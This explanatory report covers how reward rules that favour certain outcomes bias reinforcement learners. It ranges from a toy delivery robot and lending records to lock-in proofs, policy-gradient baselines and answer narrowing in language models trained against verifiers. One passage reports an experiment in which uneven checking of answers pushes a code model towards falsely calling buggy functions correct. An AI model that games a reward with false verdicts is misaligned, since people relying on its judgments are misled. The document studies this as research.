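# How rewarding only favoured outcomes biases what a learning system decides

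## What the bias is and what it is not

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number (the reward), and an update then makes actions that received higher rewards more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out that this differs from learning by worked examples because the learner finds out the reward for each choice it makes, but not which choice would have been best. The reward rule and the learner's own past choices therefore determine what it can find out. *Favoured outcomes* are those the rule strengthens more than others of equal or greater worth, and favouring them can lead the learner to make decisions that its designer would have rejected.

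A delivery robot that chooses each morning between a river path and a hill road illustrates most of the terms. Parcels arrive on time on 80% of river trips and 60% of hill trips, but nobody knows either figure at the start. An on-time parcel earns a reward of 1, and a late one earns 0. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose, such as taking each route with a 50% chance. *Exploration* means taking a route that does not currently look best in order to learn about it. *State coverage* is the share of possible situations that the policy visits often enough to learn about. A robot that always takes the hill road learns nothing about the river path or the shortcut that starts halfway along it.

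The bias is a predictable departure from the policy a fully informed designer would choose to meet their own objective. Here the objective is on-time parcels, so a designer who knew both percentages would send the robot along the river every day. "Predictable" means that someone who knows the reward rule can say, without watching the training, which way the policy will drift or how often training will end with the wrong policy. The definition refers to the designer's own objective, so it excludes complaints about the goal itself, such as an objection residents might have to robots on the river path.

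### Three routes to the bias

Under *positive-only reinforcement*, a learning rule responds to success and ignores failure. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an old example, linear reward-inaction. When the chosen action succeeds, its probability rises from p to p + α(1 − p), where α is a step size between 0 and 1, and the other probabilities shrink in proportion. When it fails, nothing changes. If α is 0.2, one on-time hill trip raises the probability of choosing the hill road from 0.5 to 0.6, and a late hill trip the next day leaves it at 0.6. Ten on-time hill trips before the river path's first success would raise it to about 0.95, however many late ones fell in between. On average, the rule still moves the probabilities in the right direction (at even odds, one percentage point per trip towards the river), but later failures can't undo a lucky streak. The rule always ends up choosing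 one action with certainty, sometimes the wrong one, which is known as lock-in. A small enough α makes the wrong ending as rare as one likes.

A system that ignores failures can still be slow to settle on a choice. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives the example of two gambling machines that pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505. If a policy plays each machine half the time and a new policy imitates only the winning plays, the new policy plays the better machine 50.5% of the time, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. With exact success rates, it would take about 230 rounds of this to bring the better machine's share to 99%. So with unlimited data, this kind of success-only learning does reach the better machine, but slowly. It settles on the worse one when the data are finite and chance happens to favour that machine.

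A reward can also treat outcomes unequally for reasons unrelated to their worth, often because one is easier to check. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked language models whether a Python function was correct. A model that answers "buggy" must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. Tests can reveal bugs but cannot prove that a function has none. The experiment therefore rewards "buggy" only when the counterexample works, but rewards "correct" without any check. (It deliberately skips the tests so that every buggy function represents one whose bug the tests miss.) Before this training, a small Qwen model for code produced a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts. If the reward for either answer is 1, the model receives an average of 0.735 for honestly answering "buggy" about a buggy function and always receives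 1 for falsely answering "correct", so training pushes it towards the false answer.

The remaining route is missing results, or one-sided feedback. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, and a judge who denies bail never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) considers a racist first policy that rejects everyone from one demographic group, so that no data about the group ever arrive. In the proof, a lender gains 1 − c on a repaid loan and loses c on a default, so it should lend wherever the chance of repayment exceeds c. If the old policy shut out a group that clears this bar, a new cut-off rule that still excludes the group scores as well on the collected data as one that lets it in, so the lender cannot tell from those data which rule is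 better. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) has a more extreme toy case, in which the decision-maker's records contain only one type of applicant and one result, success.

### What the bias resembles

Learning as intended also narrows a policy. A robot that goes from taking the river path 50% of the time to 99% has narrowed its policy sharply, and rightly so, because good actions should become more common. Narrowing is therefore evidence of bias only when the policy is compared with the full-information policy.

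Chance error is harder to separate from the bias, because many of the biased runs start with luck. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give a formula for the smallest case. Suppose the robot tries each route once and makes its third trip by whichever did better, taking the river path if they tie. Over many repetitions, the recorded success rate averages 0.752 for the river path instead of 0.8, and 0.576 for the hill road instead of 0.6. Both averages are too low because the robot is more likely to repeat a route after a lucky start, and the further trips bring the estimate back towards the true rate. After an unlucky start it is less likely to repeat the route, so the low estimate is often left uncorrected.

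Whether more data correct this bias depends on how the algorithm collects them. In simulations with three options, Nie and colleagues found that always choosing the best-looking option left the best option's estimate permanently too low. An algorithm that gives extra credit to little-tried options soon corrected that estimate. A constant error in the learning signal does not average out with more data, and it may go unnoticed. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), a simulated hopping robot was trained with such an error, and its true performance fell while the training updates showed no sign of breakdown.

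Prejudice already in the training data is a separate problem, at least at the start. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes historical bias (the data describe the world accurately, but past injustice shaped that world), representation bias (the data undersample part of the population) and measurement bias (the recorded features or results are worse proxies for some people than for others). Any of these can exist before a system makes its first decision. A feedback loop between decisions and data can create a skew without them. In one of the paper's simulations, a recommender system starts with 496 users from one group and 504 from a second group that is, on average, less interested in the promoted item. Users who do not get the recommendation leave. After 10,000 steps, 89 of the 1,000 users are from the second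 group, although it was not under-represented at the start.

Feedback can also correct inherited errors. In another run, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and new, accurate information about those users eliminated the error. In the case of the racist lender, prejudice sets the first policy and missing results keep it in place.

Finally, a reward may measure the wrong thing. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) mentions an agent that is supposed to cross a maze and is rewarded for taking little time. It may avoid the maze entirely. Exploration would not help, because an agent that had tried everything would still stay out of the maze.

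This last distinction is not always sharp, as the Python experiment shows. If "correct" pays 1 and a working counterexample pays 1.1, a model that never failed to find a counterexample would earn most by being honest about every function, which is also what the designer wants. The Qwen model's attempts, however, would earn about 0.81 on average, while answering "correct" would always earn 1, so training would start by pushing it towards the false verdict. That is the bias as defined above. If a counterexample pays only 0.9, with the same checker, even a perfect bug-finder earns more by calling every function correct, and the fault lies in what the reward measures. Equal pay is the border between the two cases. A practical test is whether a learner that could try everything, and do everything well, would still choose wrongly. If it would, only a different reward will help.

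### Why fewer visits matter

A learner tends to correct a mistaken belief about an option it uses regularly, because each try brings new evidence. If it stops trying the option, it stops correcting the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a learner that always takes the action that looks best and, after unlucky early results, leaves the truly best action "starved of data". Lambert and colleagues note that each later version of a policy learns from data that earlier versions collected, so what it can learn also depends on what they tried.

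*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) models the bias in its simplest form, with a lender whose belief consists of two counts, loans made and loans repaid. The counts change only when the lender accepts an applicant. If the lender needs an 80% repayment rate and stops lending after 7 of 10 loans are repaid, its estimate will stay at 70%, even if the true rate is 85%.

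Stopping is sometimes reasonable, though. Wei proves that if the lender values near-term income above later income, its best policy is to lend until the expected gain from continuing, including the value of what further loans would reveal, is no longer positive. This cut-off is lenient at first and tightens as evidence accumulates. If the lender cares only about its average return over an unlimited future, the best policies keep accepting some applicants whatever the record so far. Full information is therefore a demanding benchmark, and a sensible designer would accept some departures from it because learning more would cost the lender more than the information is worth.

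### Measuring how far a language model has narrowed

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models trained on mathematics and code. The reward, usually 1 or 0, is set by a *verifier*, a program that accepts or rejects each answer. A common training method, *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of answers to each problem and uses their average reward as the *baseline*. Answers above the baseline count as positive and those below it as negative (*DeepDiver*, 2025). In the standard version, an answer's score is its reward minus the baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). If two of eight answers are right, the baseline is 0.25, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

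Unlike linear reward-inaction, GRPO makes failed answers less likely. But if all eight answers in a group are wrong, all eight scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will have a right answer in a group of eight only about 8% of the time. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) reports that the solvable problems a model stops being able to solve are among those like this, whose right answers are too rare to appear reliably in the groups.

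*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reported that their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. To estimate pass@k for a problem, they draw n answers, count the correct ones, and compute one minus the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. *Answer coverage* is pass@k at large k, and it depends heavily on rare successes. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, calculates that a problem a model solves with probability 0.01 per attempt has a 0.92 probability of being solved at least once in 256 attempts. At 0.0001 per attempt, that probability is 0.025.

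Accuracy and coverage can therefore move in opposite directions. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which one system solves three problems with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another solves them with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt per problem, the first system solves 53% of the problems on average and the second 13%. With 20 attempts per problem, the first solves about 67% and the second about 84%.

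*Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99-to-1 split has about 0.08 bits. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which entropy fell steadily during training against verifiers, and other work in which trained models beat their *base model* (the same model before this training) when given one attempt per problem but did worse than it when given many. A drop in entropy does not always mean that a model can solve fewer problems, because the model may only have settled on one way of writing out a solution.

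### What each kind of evidence can establish

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats training as a shift of probability among solution strategies that many problems share. Under its assumptions, it proves that once strategies specialise, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the chance of success on at least one problem. How much this matters in a real run has to be measured. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of programs, and after reinforcement learning the model had a higher pass@k than its starting point at every k up to 256, where it scored 96.3% compared with 85.7%. This result is consistent with the theorem, which allows a large overall gain alongside a loss on one problem and so does not imply that coverage always shrinks.

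In a simulation, the researcher knows the true value of every option, so they can measure directly how far the learned policy is from the right one, and they can repeat the run a thousand times. A simulation can therefore show that a mechanism is enough to produce the bias, but not how often that mechanism operates outside the simulation.

Controlled training of language models gets closer to systems in use and can still isolate a cause. Bottman and Oblomkov compared their checked reward with a random reward that had the same expected value at the start but ignored whether the counterexample worked, so a difference in where the runs ended was evidence that the checking mattered. Such findings are limited to the models and tasks tested, and the way results are measured can mislead. Yang compared one trained model with its base model on the same 1,000 problems under three limits on answer length.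 The base model never overtook the trained one at 8,000 tokens (word fragments), appeared to at 16,000 but without statistical support, and did so with statistical support at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit had cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers and 12.2% of the trained model's.

Lending and hiring records show whom an institution approved and how those people fared. On their own, they cannot show how the rejected applicants would have fared, which the definition of the bias requires. The useful records are therefore those that include some approvals the usual policy would not have made.

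Observing deployed systems can show that a pattern exists at scale, but it is weakest as evidence of what causes the pattern. In an example from Lambert and colleagues, a news recommender that optimises for clicks may lead editors to write different headlines. A before-and-after comparison then mixes the system's own drift with a change in the news available to it.

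## Mathematical results on learners that strengthen only what succeeded

The linear reward-inaction rule raises the chosen action's probability from p to p + α(1 − p) after a success and changes nothing after a failure. It is simple enough to analyse exactly. Norman introduced the rule in mathematical psychology, and Shapiro and Narendra arrived at it independently in engineering. According to *On ergodic two-armed bandits* (2009), general results on when the rule converges to the better option appeared about thirty years later.

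*When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) gives a reason someone might want such a rule. The owners of a fund divide it between two traders and check one of them each day, choosing each with a probability equal to his share. If that trader has had an outstanding day, he receives part of the other's share, but he loses nothing after a poor day because the owners want to keep both traders motivated.

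### Why the rule settles on one action

Suppose the delivery robot follows this rule, and let p be its probability of taking the river path. The success rates are dA = 0.8 for the river and dB = 0.6 for the hill. With probability p·dA the robot takes the river and arrives on time, and p rises by α(1 − p). With probability (1 − p)·dB it takes the hill and arrives on time, and p falls by αp. Late parcels leave p where it was. The expected change per trip is therefore

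α·p(1 − p)·dA − α·p(1 − p)·dB = α·p(1 − p)(dA − dB).

This change is positive whenever the river is the better route. At α = 0.1 and p = 0.5, it is half a percentage point per trip. But when the robot rarely takes the river, the factor p(1 − p) makes the change very small, about 0.02 percentage points per trip at p = 0.01.

The same calculation shows why the rule always settles. Because the expected value of p never falls and p cannot exceed 1, p approaches a limit by a standard theorem. The limit must be 0 or 1, because at any value in between the robot would keep taking both routes, and each on-time parcel would move p by a fixed fraction of the distance to one end.

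If the two routes are equally good, the rule favours neither on average, but it still settles on one of them. Lamberton and colleagues show that in this case the chance of settling on a route equals its starting probability. A robot that starts by taking the hill 90% of the time would permanently drop an equally good river path in nine runs out of ten.

The robot can lock in on the worse route because its probability of trying the better one can shrink too quickly. Suppose it starts at even odds with α = 0.1 and happens to take only the hill. Six trips in ten succeed, and each success cuts the river's probability by a tenth, so that probability falls by about 6% per trip on average. Added up over all future trips, the river's probabilities come to only about 0.5/0.06, or 8.3. Because this sum is finite, there is a positive probability that the robot never takes the river. If the sum were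 infinite, the robot would be certain to take the river at some point.

### How often it settles on the wrong one

Lamberton and colleagues prove that the chance that the learner ends on the wrong choice is above zero at every constant α and tends to zero as α shrinks. When the learner starts with equal probabilities and α = 0.1, their general bounds put this chance between about 1 in 100,000 and 99%, which is too wide a range to be useful here.

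The following estimate is the report's own approximation, not a published result. It treats p as a quantity that drifts by its expected step and jitters around that drift, which mathematicians call a diffusion approximation. The variance of a single step is roughly 0.7·α²·p(1 − p), where 0.7 is the average of the two success rates. The chance of ending on the hill is then

(e^(−cp) − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c)), with c = 2(dA − dB)/(0.7α).

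| Starting chance of taking the river | α | Approximate chance of ending on the hill | Limits on the exact chance | Trips to reach 99% river on the average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.2–0.4% | 460 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 5% | 4.6–6.0% | 230 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 19% | 18–20% | 115 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 56% | 54–58% | 340 |

The limits in the fourth column, also calculated for this report, do not depend on the approximation. The formula gives an upper limit on the true chance if c is chosen so that the expected value of e^(−cp) never rises from one trip to the next, and a lower limit if c is chosen so that it never falls. For these success rates, c = 0.55/α meets the first condition and c = 0.607/α meets the second.

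When the routes differ by 20 percentage points, halving the step from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the training time and cuts wrong endings from about one run in twenty to one in three hundred. Avoiding wrong endings takes much more training when the routes are close. For the two gambling machines mentioned earlier, with payout rates of 0.495 and 0.505, the same approximation gives a 12% chance of a wrong ending even at α = 0.01, and the average path takes about 46,000 plays to reach 99%.

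The choice of starting policy affects the result even more than the step size does. A robot that begins with a 10% chance of taking the river ends up on the hill more often than not, even though each update, on average, raises its chance of taking the river.

### Making failures count

One fix is to update after failures too. *Extended Distributed Learning Automata* (2013) gives the general form. A success raises the chosen action's probability with step size a, as before, while a failure removes a fraction b of that probability and divides it among the other actions. Reward-inaction is the case b = 0.

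With b = a, the robot never settles on either route, because a late parcel always moves some probability to the other one. The expected step implies that the river's average share tends to (1 − dB)/((1 − dA) + (1 − dB)), which is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The robot then delivers about 73% of its parcels on time, compared with about 79% for reward-inaction at α = 0.1, averaged over the runs that end well and the runs that end badly. The rate is lower because even the river path fails on one trip in five, and punishing each of those failures in full repeatedly moves probability away from the best route.

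A much smaller penalty does better. If b is a twentieth of a and both steps are small, the river's share settles near 95%, for an average of about 79% on time, and no run gets stuck on the hill permanently. So failures need to count, but the right weight for them depends on success rates that the designer does not know.

### How a baseline decides what counts as failure

Policy gradient methods, such as GRPO, keep a numerical score for each action, turn the scores into probabilities, and adjust the scores in the direction that appears to raise the average reward. They usually subtract a baseline from the reward before making the adjustment. If the baseline is below every reward, the result is always positive, and the method strengthens every action it takes.

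*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can cause lock-in. The learner chooses between two actions with fixed rewards, 1 for the better and 0 for the worse. It uses *natural policy gradient*, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action just taken, so rare actions cause large changes. With a constant step size α and a fixed negative baseline b, there is a positive probability that the learner takes the worse action forever.

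With b = −1 and α = 0.5, subtracting b turns the rewards of 1 and 0 into 2 and 1, so even the worse action counts as a success. If a learner starts at even odds and keeps taking the worse action, its probability of choosing the better one falls from 50% to 27%, 16%, 9% and 6%. The chance of avoiding the better action every time is 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 and so on, which levels off at about 0.24, so roughly a quarter of learners with these settings would never try the better action.

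In simulations with b = −1, Chung and colleagues ran 100 learners for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share that converged to the worse action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

This result requires the negative baseline. With any fixed baseline between 0 and 1, the worse action scores below zero and the better one above zero, so either choice moves the learner towards the better action and it cannot get stuck. The task and the rewards are the same in both cases, and only the baseline, which separates success from failure, is different.

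### Why lower variance is not the explanation

The usual argument for a baseline is that it reduces variance, making the updates less noisy without changing their average. Chung and colleagues separated this effect from the one just described. The variance depends on how far the baseline is from the value that minimizes variance, so baselines half a unit above and half a unit below that value give exactly the same variance.

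They compared such a pair of baselines on a task with three actions that gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. At the start, the learner took the best action with a probability of about 0.6%, the middle one with 12% and the worst with 88%. Although the two baselines gave equal variance, all fifteen runs with the higher one ended on the best action, while some runs with the lower one ended on the middle action. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended on the middle action.

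The paper's theorem on three actions explains why. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, the middle action's reward, and that action then counts as a success whenever the learner takes it. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, the highest reward, only the best action counts as a success. This baseline has a higher variance, but it leads the learner to the best action with probability 1. However, a designer would have to know the two highest rewards to set it.

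### The committal rate

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) defines the *committal rate*, a general measure of how readily a method locks in. It describes how fast the total probability of all other actions shrinks when a learner takes the same action on every trip. If that probability shrinks like 1/t^κ after t trips, the committal rate is κ. The rate is 0 if the probability does not shrink towards zero, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

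The critical value is 1. If the learner tries something else on trip t with probability 1/(t + 1), the chance that it has not done so after T trips is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1). This tends to zero, so the learner is certain to try an alternative eventually. If the probability is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the product tends to one half, so half of all such learners would never try anything else.

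Mei and colleagues prove that a method is certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate when all rewards are positive, so it can fail to reach the best action. The plain policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1 because its updates shrink as one action comes to dominate. Reward-inaction with a constant step resembles the natural gradient in this respect, since every success removes a fixed fraction of the other actions' probability.

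A low committal rate isn't enough, because a learner that never updates has a rate of 0 and learns nothing. Mei and colleagues also worked with noiseless rewards, which they describe as a significant limitation.

Broadly, the paper shows that a method that responds in the same way to repeated good choices and repeated bad ones can't be certain to reach the best policy if its shortfall shrinks faster than 1/t. The paper offers this as an explanation of why popular training methods, many of them based on the natural gradient, give such different results when researchers rerun them with different random seeds.

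It also suggests running the fast method several times and keeping the best result. If each run has a 19% chance of failing, as in the reward-inaction example with α = 0.2, the chance that three independent runs all fail is less than 1%. This requires measuring the finished policies accurately enough to tell which is best.

### How a value baseline restores convergence

A baseline can help natural policy gradient by slowing its updates. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that if the baseline is the true average reward of the current policy, natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1, and the expected shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1/t.

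Suppose the robot now takes the hill on 99% of trips. Its average reward is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.602, so a hill trip scores −0.002 on average and a river trip +0.198. Without the baseline, the average hill trip would score 0.6, and the robot would keep strengthening a route it already takes nearly all the time. With more than two actions, a dominant action can still score above the average if some of the others are worse, but its score shrinks towards zero as its probability approaches 1. With the baseline, the committal rate falls from infinity to 1.

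The variance cannot explain why natural policy gradient is certain to converge with the baseline but not without it, because the variance is unbounded in both cases. The method divides a river trip's score by the river's probability, so the river's contribution to the variance grows without limit as river trips become rarer. In the example, that contribution is about 4 with the baseline and 64 without it, and both figures grow roughly tenfold if the river's probability falls from 1% to 0.1%.

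The guarantee depends on conditions that would be hard to meet in real training, so it does not rule out the narrowing seen in language models. The baseline must be the policy's true average reward, but methods such as GRPO estimate it from a few samples. When rewards are noisy, the proof also uses a learning rate calculated from the true reward of the action just taken.

### Unequal learning rates for good and bad surprises

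Some learners estimate what each option is worth instead of adjusting probabilities directly. After each result, they move the estimate part of the way towards the reward received. Many models of human learning use two learning rates, α₊ when the result is better than the estimate and α₋ when it is worse. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, call it a positivity bias when α₊ is larger. Positive-only reinforcement is similar to the case in which α₋ is zero.

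Consider an option that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise pays 0, and let Q be the learner's estimate. A success raises Q by α₊(1 − Q) and a failure lowers it by α₋Q. On average these balance when p·α₊(1 − Q) = (1 − p)·α₋Q, which gives

Q = α₊p / (α₊p + α₋(1 − p)).

With equal rates, Q settles at p, the correct value. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, a 50% gamble settles at 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. An option that always pays 0.6 settles at 0.6 whatever the rates, because the prediction error is zero once the estimate is right. The learner therefore prefers a gamble worth 0.5 on average to a certain 0.6, and more experience does not correct the error.

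Reversing the learning rates produces the opposite mistake. With a rate of 0.1 for good surprises and 0.3 for bad ones, the learner's estimate for a gamble that pays out 80% of the time settles at about 0.57, so the learner chooses the certain 0.6. This mistake is harder to correct because a learner that avoids the gamble stops receiving results from it (the "hot stove effect").

A positively biased learner still ranks options correctly when every reward is either 1 or 0, because the learned value Q rises with the probability of reward p. It would value the river path at 0.92 and the hill road at 0.82, so it would still prefer the river path. The bias therefore causes wrong choices mainly when some options have more variable rewards than others, or when it narrows the gap between two learned values so much that chance can reverse their order.

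A positivity bias can even help a learner. Hoxha and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 learners over 200 generations. In each generation, the worst 5% left no descendants and the best 5% left two each. When the two options paid out 25% and 75% of the time, all 100 runs ended with a positivity bias, whatever the starting values. When they paid out 45% and 95% of the time, 64% of the runs ended with the opposite bias. The researchers' explanation is that learners do better when they give more weight to the rarer kind of result.

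The formula explains part of this pattern. With a three-to-one ratio of learning rates, it widens the gap between options that pay out 5% and 55% of the time from 0.50 to 0.65, but narrows the gap between 45% and 95% to 0.27. It cannot explain the whole pattern, because it also narrows the gap between 25% and 75% to 0.40, and the bias still evolved there. Those learners had only 20 trials with each pair of options, so their estimates had little time to settle.

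The evidence that people learn this way is that they repeat past choices more often than the results justify, but habit could also explain this. Under *perseveration*, a person who has made a choice becomes more likely to repeat it, whether or not it was rewarded. Hoxha and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nine datasets that found evidence for both processes, so repetition alone does not show that someone gives too much weight to good results. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to compare what happens after good and bad results of the same choice, since habit should have the same effect after either. The same comparison would be necessary for a language model that kept repeating a rewarded choice. In the simulations, perseveration evolved much less reliably than positivity bias. At reward rates of 25% and 75%, it appeared in 36% of the runs that began with random settings.

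### How far the lock-in results reach

The plain policy gradient samples from its own policy but is not liable to lock in. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that it converges to the best action with a constant learning rate, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the proof to constant learning rates of any size. The method never keeps taking a single action forever, so it always tries alternatives again. Small steps are a remedy for lock-in under reward-inaction, but not every method needs them.

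For reward-inaction itself, a designer can shrink the step over time instead of choosing a small constant. Lamberton and colleagues show that a step of 1/(n + 1) on trip n never leads to the wrong route, whatever the success rates. With this step, the river's probability falls slowly enough during an unbroken run of hill trips that its probabilities on future trips add up to infinity. A step that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/√(n + 1), can still lead to the wrong route, because its larger later steps cut the river's probability so quickly during such a run that the sum is finite.

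A learner that is certain to find the best action eventually may still take too long to be useful. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* includes a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, in which the best action was worth 0.97 and the second best 0.95. The learner began with an 88% probability of taking the second best action and needed about 8 million iterations to move away from it. Kaelbling and colleagues call guarantees of eventual convergence "reassuring, but useless in practical terms", and say that a learner that quickly reaches 99% of the best performance may be preferable.

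Continued exploration protects the learner more directly. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient converges to the best action with any bounded baseline if the learner keeps trying every action often enough and corrects its updates for how often it tries each one. The minimum probability of each action can be constant, or it can fall over time as long as it falls more slowly than 1/√t. If the robot always kept a 5% chance of taking the hill, it would lose about one on-time parcel in every hundred trips. That loss is modest when the two routes are similar, but it would be serious if the hill often destroyed the parcel.

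Most of the worked examples have two actions, and learning is harder with more. Suppose the robot has ten routes, one with an on-time rate of 80% and nine with 60%, and is equally likely to choose any of them at first. Under reward-inaction, the nine worse routes together affect the best one exactly as a single hill road would, so the last row of the table applies, and the robot settles on a worse route 56% of the time at α = 0.1. Reducing this to 5% requires an α of about 0.019, and the average path to 99% then takes about 1,800 trips.

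Recording each action's results can save much of that time. In a ten-action simulation in *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models* (2015), reward-inaction took 2,000 steps to converge. A rule that estimated each action's success rate and moved towards the action with the highest estimate took 1,500 steps, and a version that compared several candidate estimates at once took 300.

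Tasks with many situations add another difficulty, because a learner must reach a situation before it can learn what to do there. Chung and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of four rooms. The goals in the two rooms next to the start gave rewards of 0.3 and 0.6, and the goal in the far room gave 1. With a baseline one unit below the minimum-variance value, the learner ended up with a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the learner behaved more variably and earned more reward, but still fell short of the best policy.

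*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* extends its convergence proof to tasks with many situations, but the proof assumes that training has a positive probability of starting in every situation. A robot that always sets out from the same depot does not meet that condition.

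## Why a right-or-wrong reward narrows a language model's answers

The delivery robot had one best route, but many mathematics problems and programming tasks have several equally good solutions. Training a language model against a verifier, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so all correct answers get the same reward. The average reward is then the probability that the model answers correctly, however it divides that probability among the correct answers.

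*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible answers. The base model gives answers 1 to 5 with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only answers 1, 2 and 3 are correct, so its average reward is 0.50. Every model that is always right gets the maximum average reward of 1, whether it uses all three correct answers or only answer 1.

One of these models stays closest to the base model. Its probabilities are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which come from discarding the wrong answers and dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.50. Dymetman calls this the *filtered model*. It is always right, and it gives the correct answers in the same proportions as the base model does.

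A designer who needs only one right answer to this problem loses nothing if the model always gives the same one. The other right answers matter if circumstances change, for example if a software library drops a function that one solution relies on. If answer 2 stopped working, the filtered model would still be right 56% of the time, a model that split its answers evenly would be right 67% of the time, and a model that only gave answer 2 would never be right. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that the even split does best in the worst case when an answer stops working, and they make it their target. Dymetman's target is the filtered model, which keeps whatever the base model has learned about which solutions are more common.

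### How a penalty selects the filtered model

Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, then average over the answers the trained model gives. The model's score is

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The filtered model has made each correct answer twice as likely, so its divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. A model that always gives answer 1 has made that answer ten times as likely, so its divergence is ln 10, or 2.30. At β = 0.2, the filtered model scores 0.86 and the one-answer model 0.54.

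The best possible distribution multiplies the base model's probability for each correct answer by e^(1/β), keeps the wrong answers' probabilities the same, and then rescales the total to 1. At β = 0.455 the factor is 9, which makes the model right 90% of the time. Every correct answer gets the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. Dymetman proves that this distribution approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero.

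In principle, then, a weak penalty is enough to preserve all the correct answers. But the penalty has to be weak for the model to be accurate, and a weak penalty gives a varied model only a slightly higher score than a narrow one. At β = 0.01, the filtered model scores 0.993 and the one-answer model 0.977. The right strength also depends on the base model. By Dymetman's formula, a target of 90% correct needs a β of about 0.45 if the base model is right half the time, and 0.23 if it is right a tenth of the time. Some recent training recipes omit the penalty.

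### Why a limited model can collapse anyway

The filtered model is only useful as a target if the trained model can represent it. A language model writes one token at a time, and for some verifiers no model of this type can match the filtered distribution. Training then has to produce a different distribution that the model can represent, and when β is small, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety.

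Dymetman compares two candidates for the five-answer problem. The varied candidate is right 93% of the time and gives the correct answers in the filtered model's proportions. The narrow candidate is right 98% of the time but gives answer 3 on 88% of attempts. The narrow candidate scores higher at any β below about 0.064.

He also works through a small example exactly. The model writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the answer is correct if the first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The base model is right about 35% of the time. The trained model is restricted to choosing the last symbol based only on the middle one. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which this model can produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, the model wrote 000 on 97% of attempts. It almost never wrote the six correct sequences in which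 the middle symbol differs from the other two, although the filtered model would write one of them about half the time.

The handicap explains only part of this collapse. To always be right, the handicapped model must pair each middle symbol with a single first symbol, so it can keep at most three of the nine correct sequences, but it doesn't have to drop to one. A model that wrote 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions would also always be right, and it would incur a smaller penalty than a model that wrote only 000. The training procedure, which raised the score in small steps, therefore missed a better solution.

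Dymetman found a similar failure after removing the handicap. Training that started from the base model still collapsed at small β, while training that started from a solution found at a moderate β collapsed much less. He calls the link between small β and collapse a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. For the handicapped model, more variety also came with lower accuracy. The version that best covered the filtered model's answers, by one standard measure, was right only about 39% of the time.

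*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes a model to collapse onto a few answers, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. But a right-or-wrong reward scores all correct answers equally, so maximising the average doesn't favour any one of them. The pressure must therefore come from how training moves towards the maximum.

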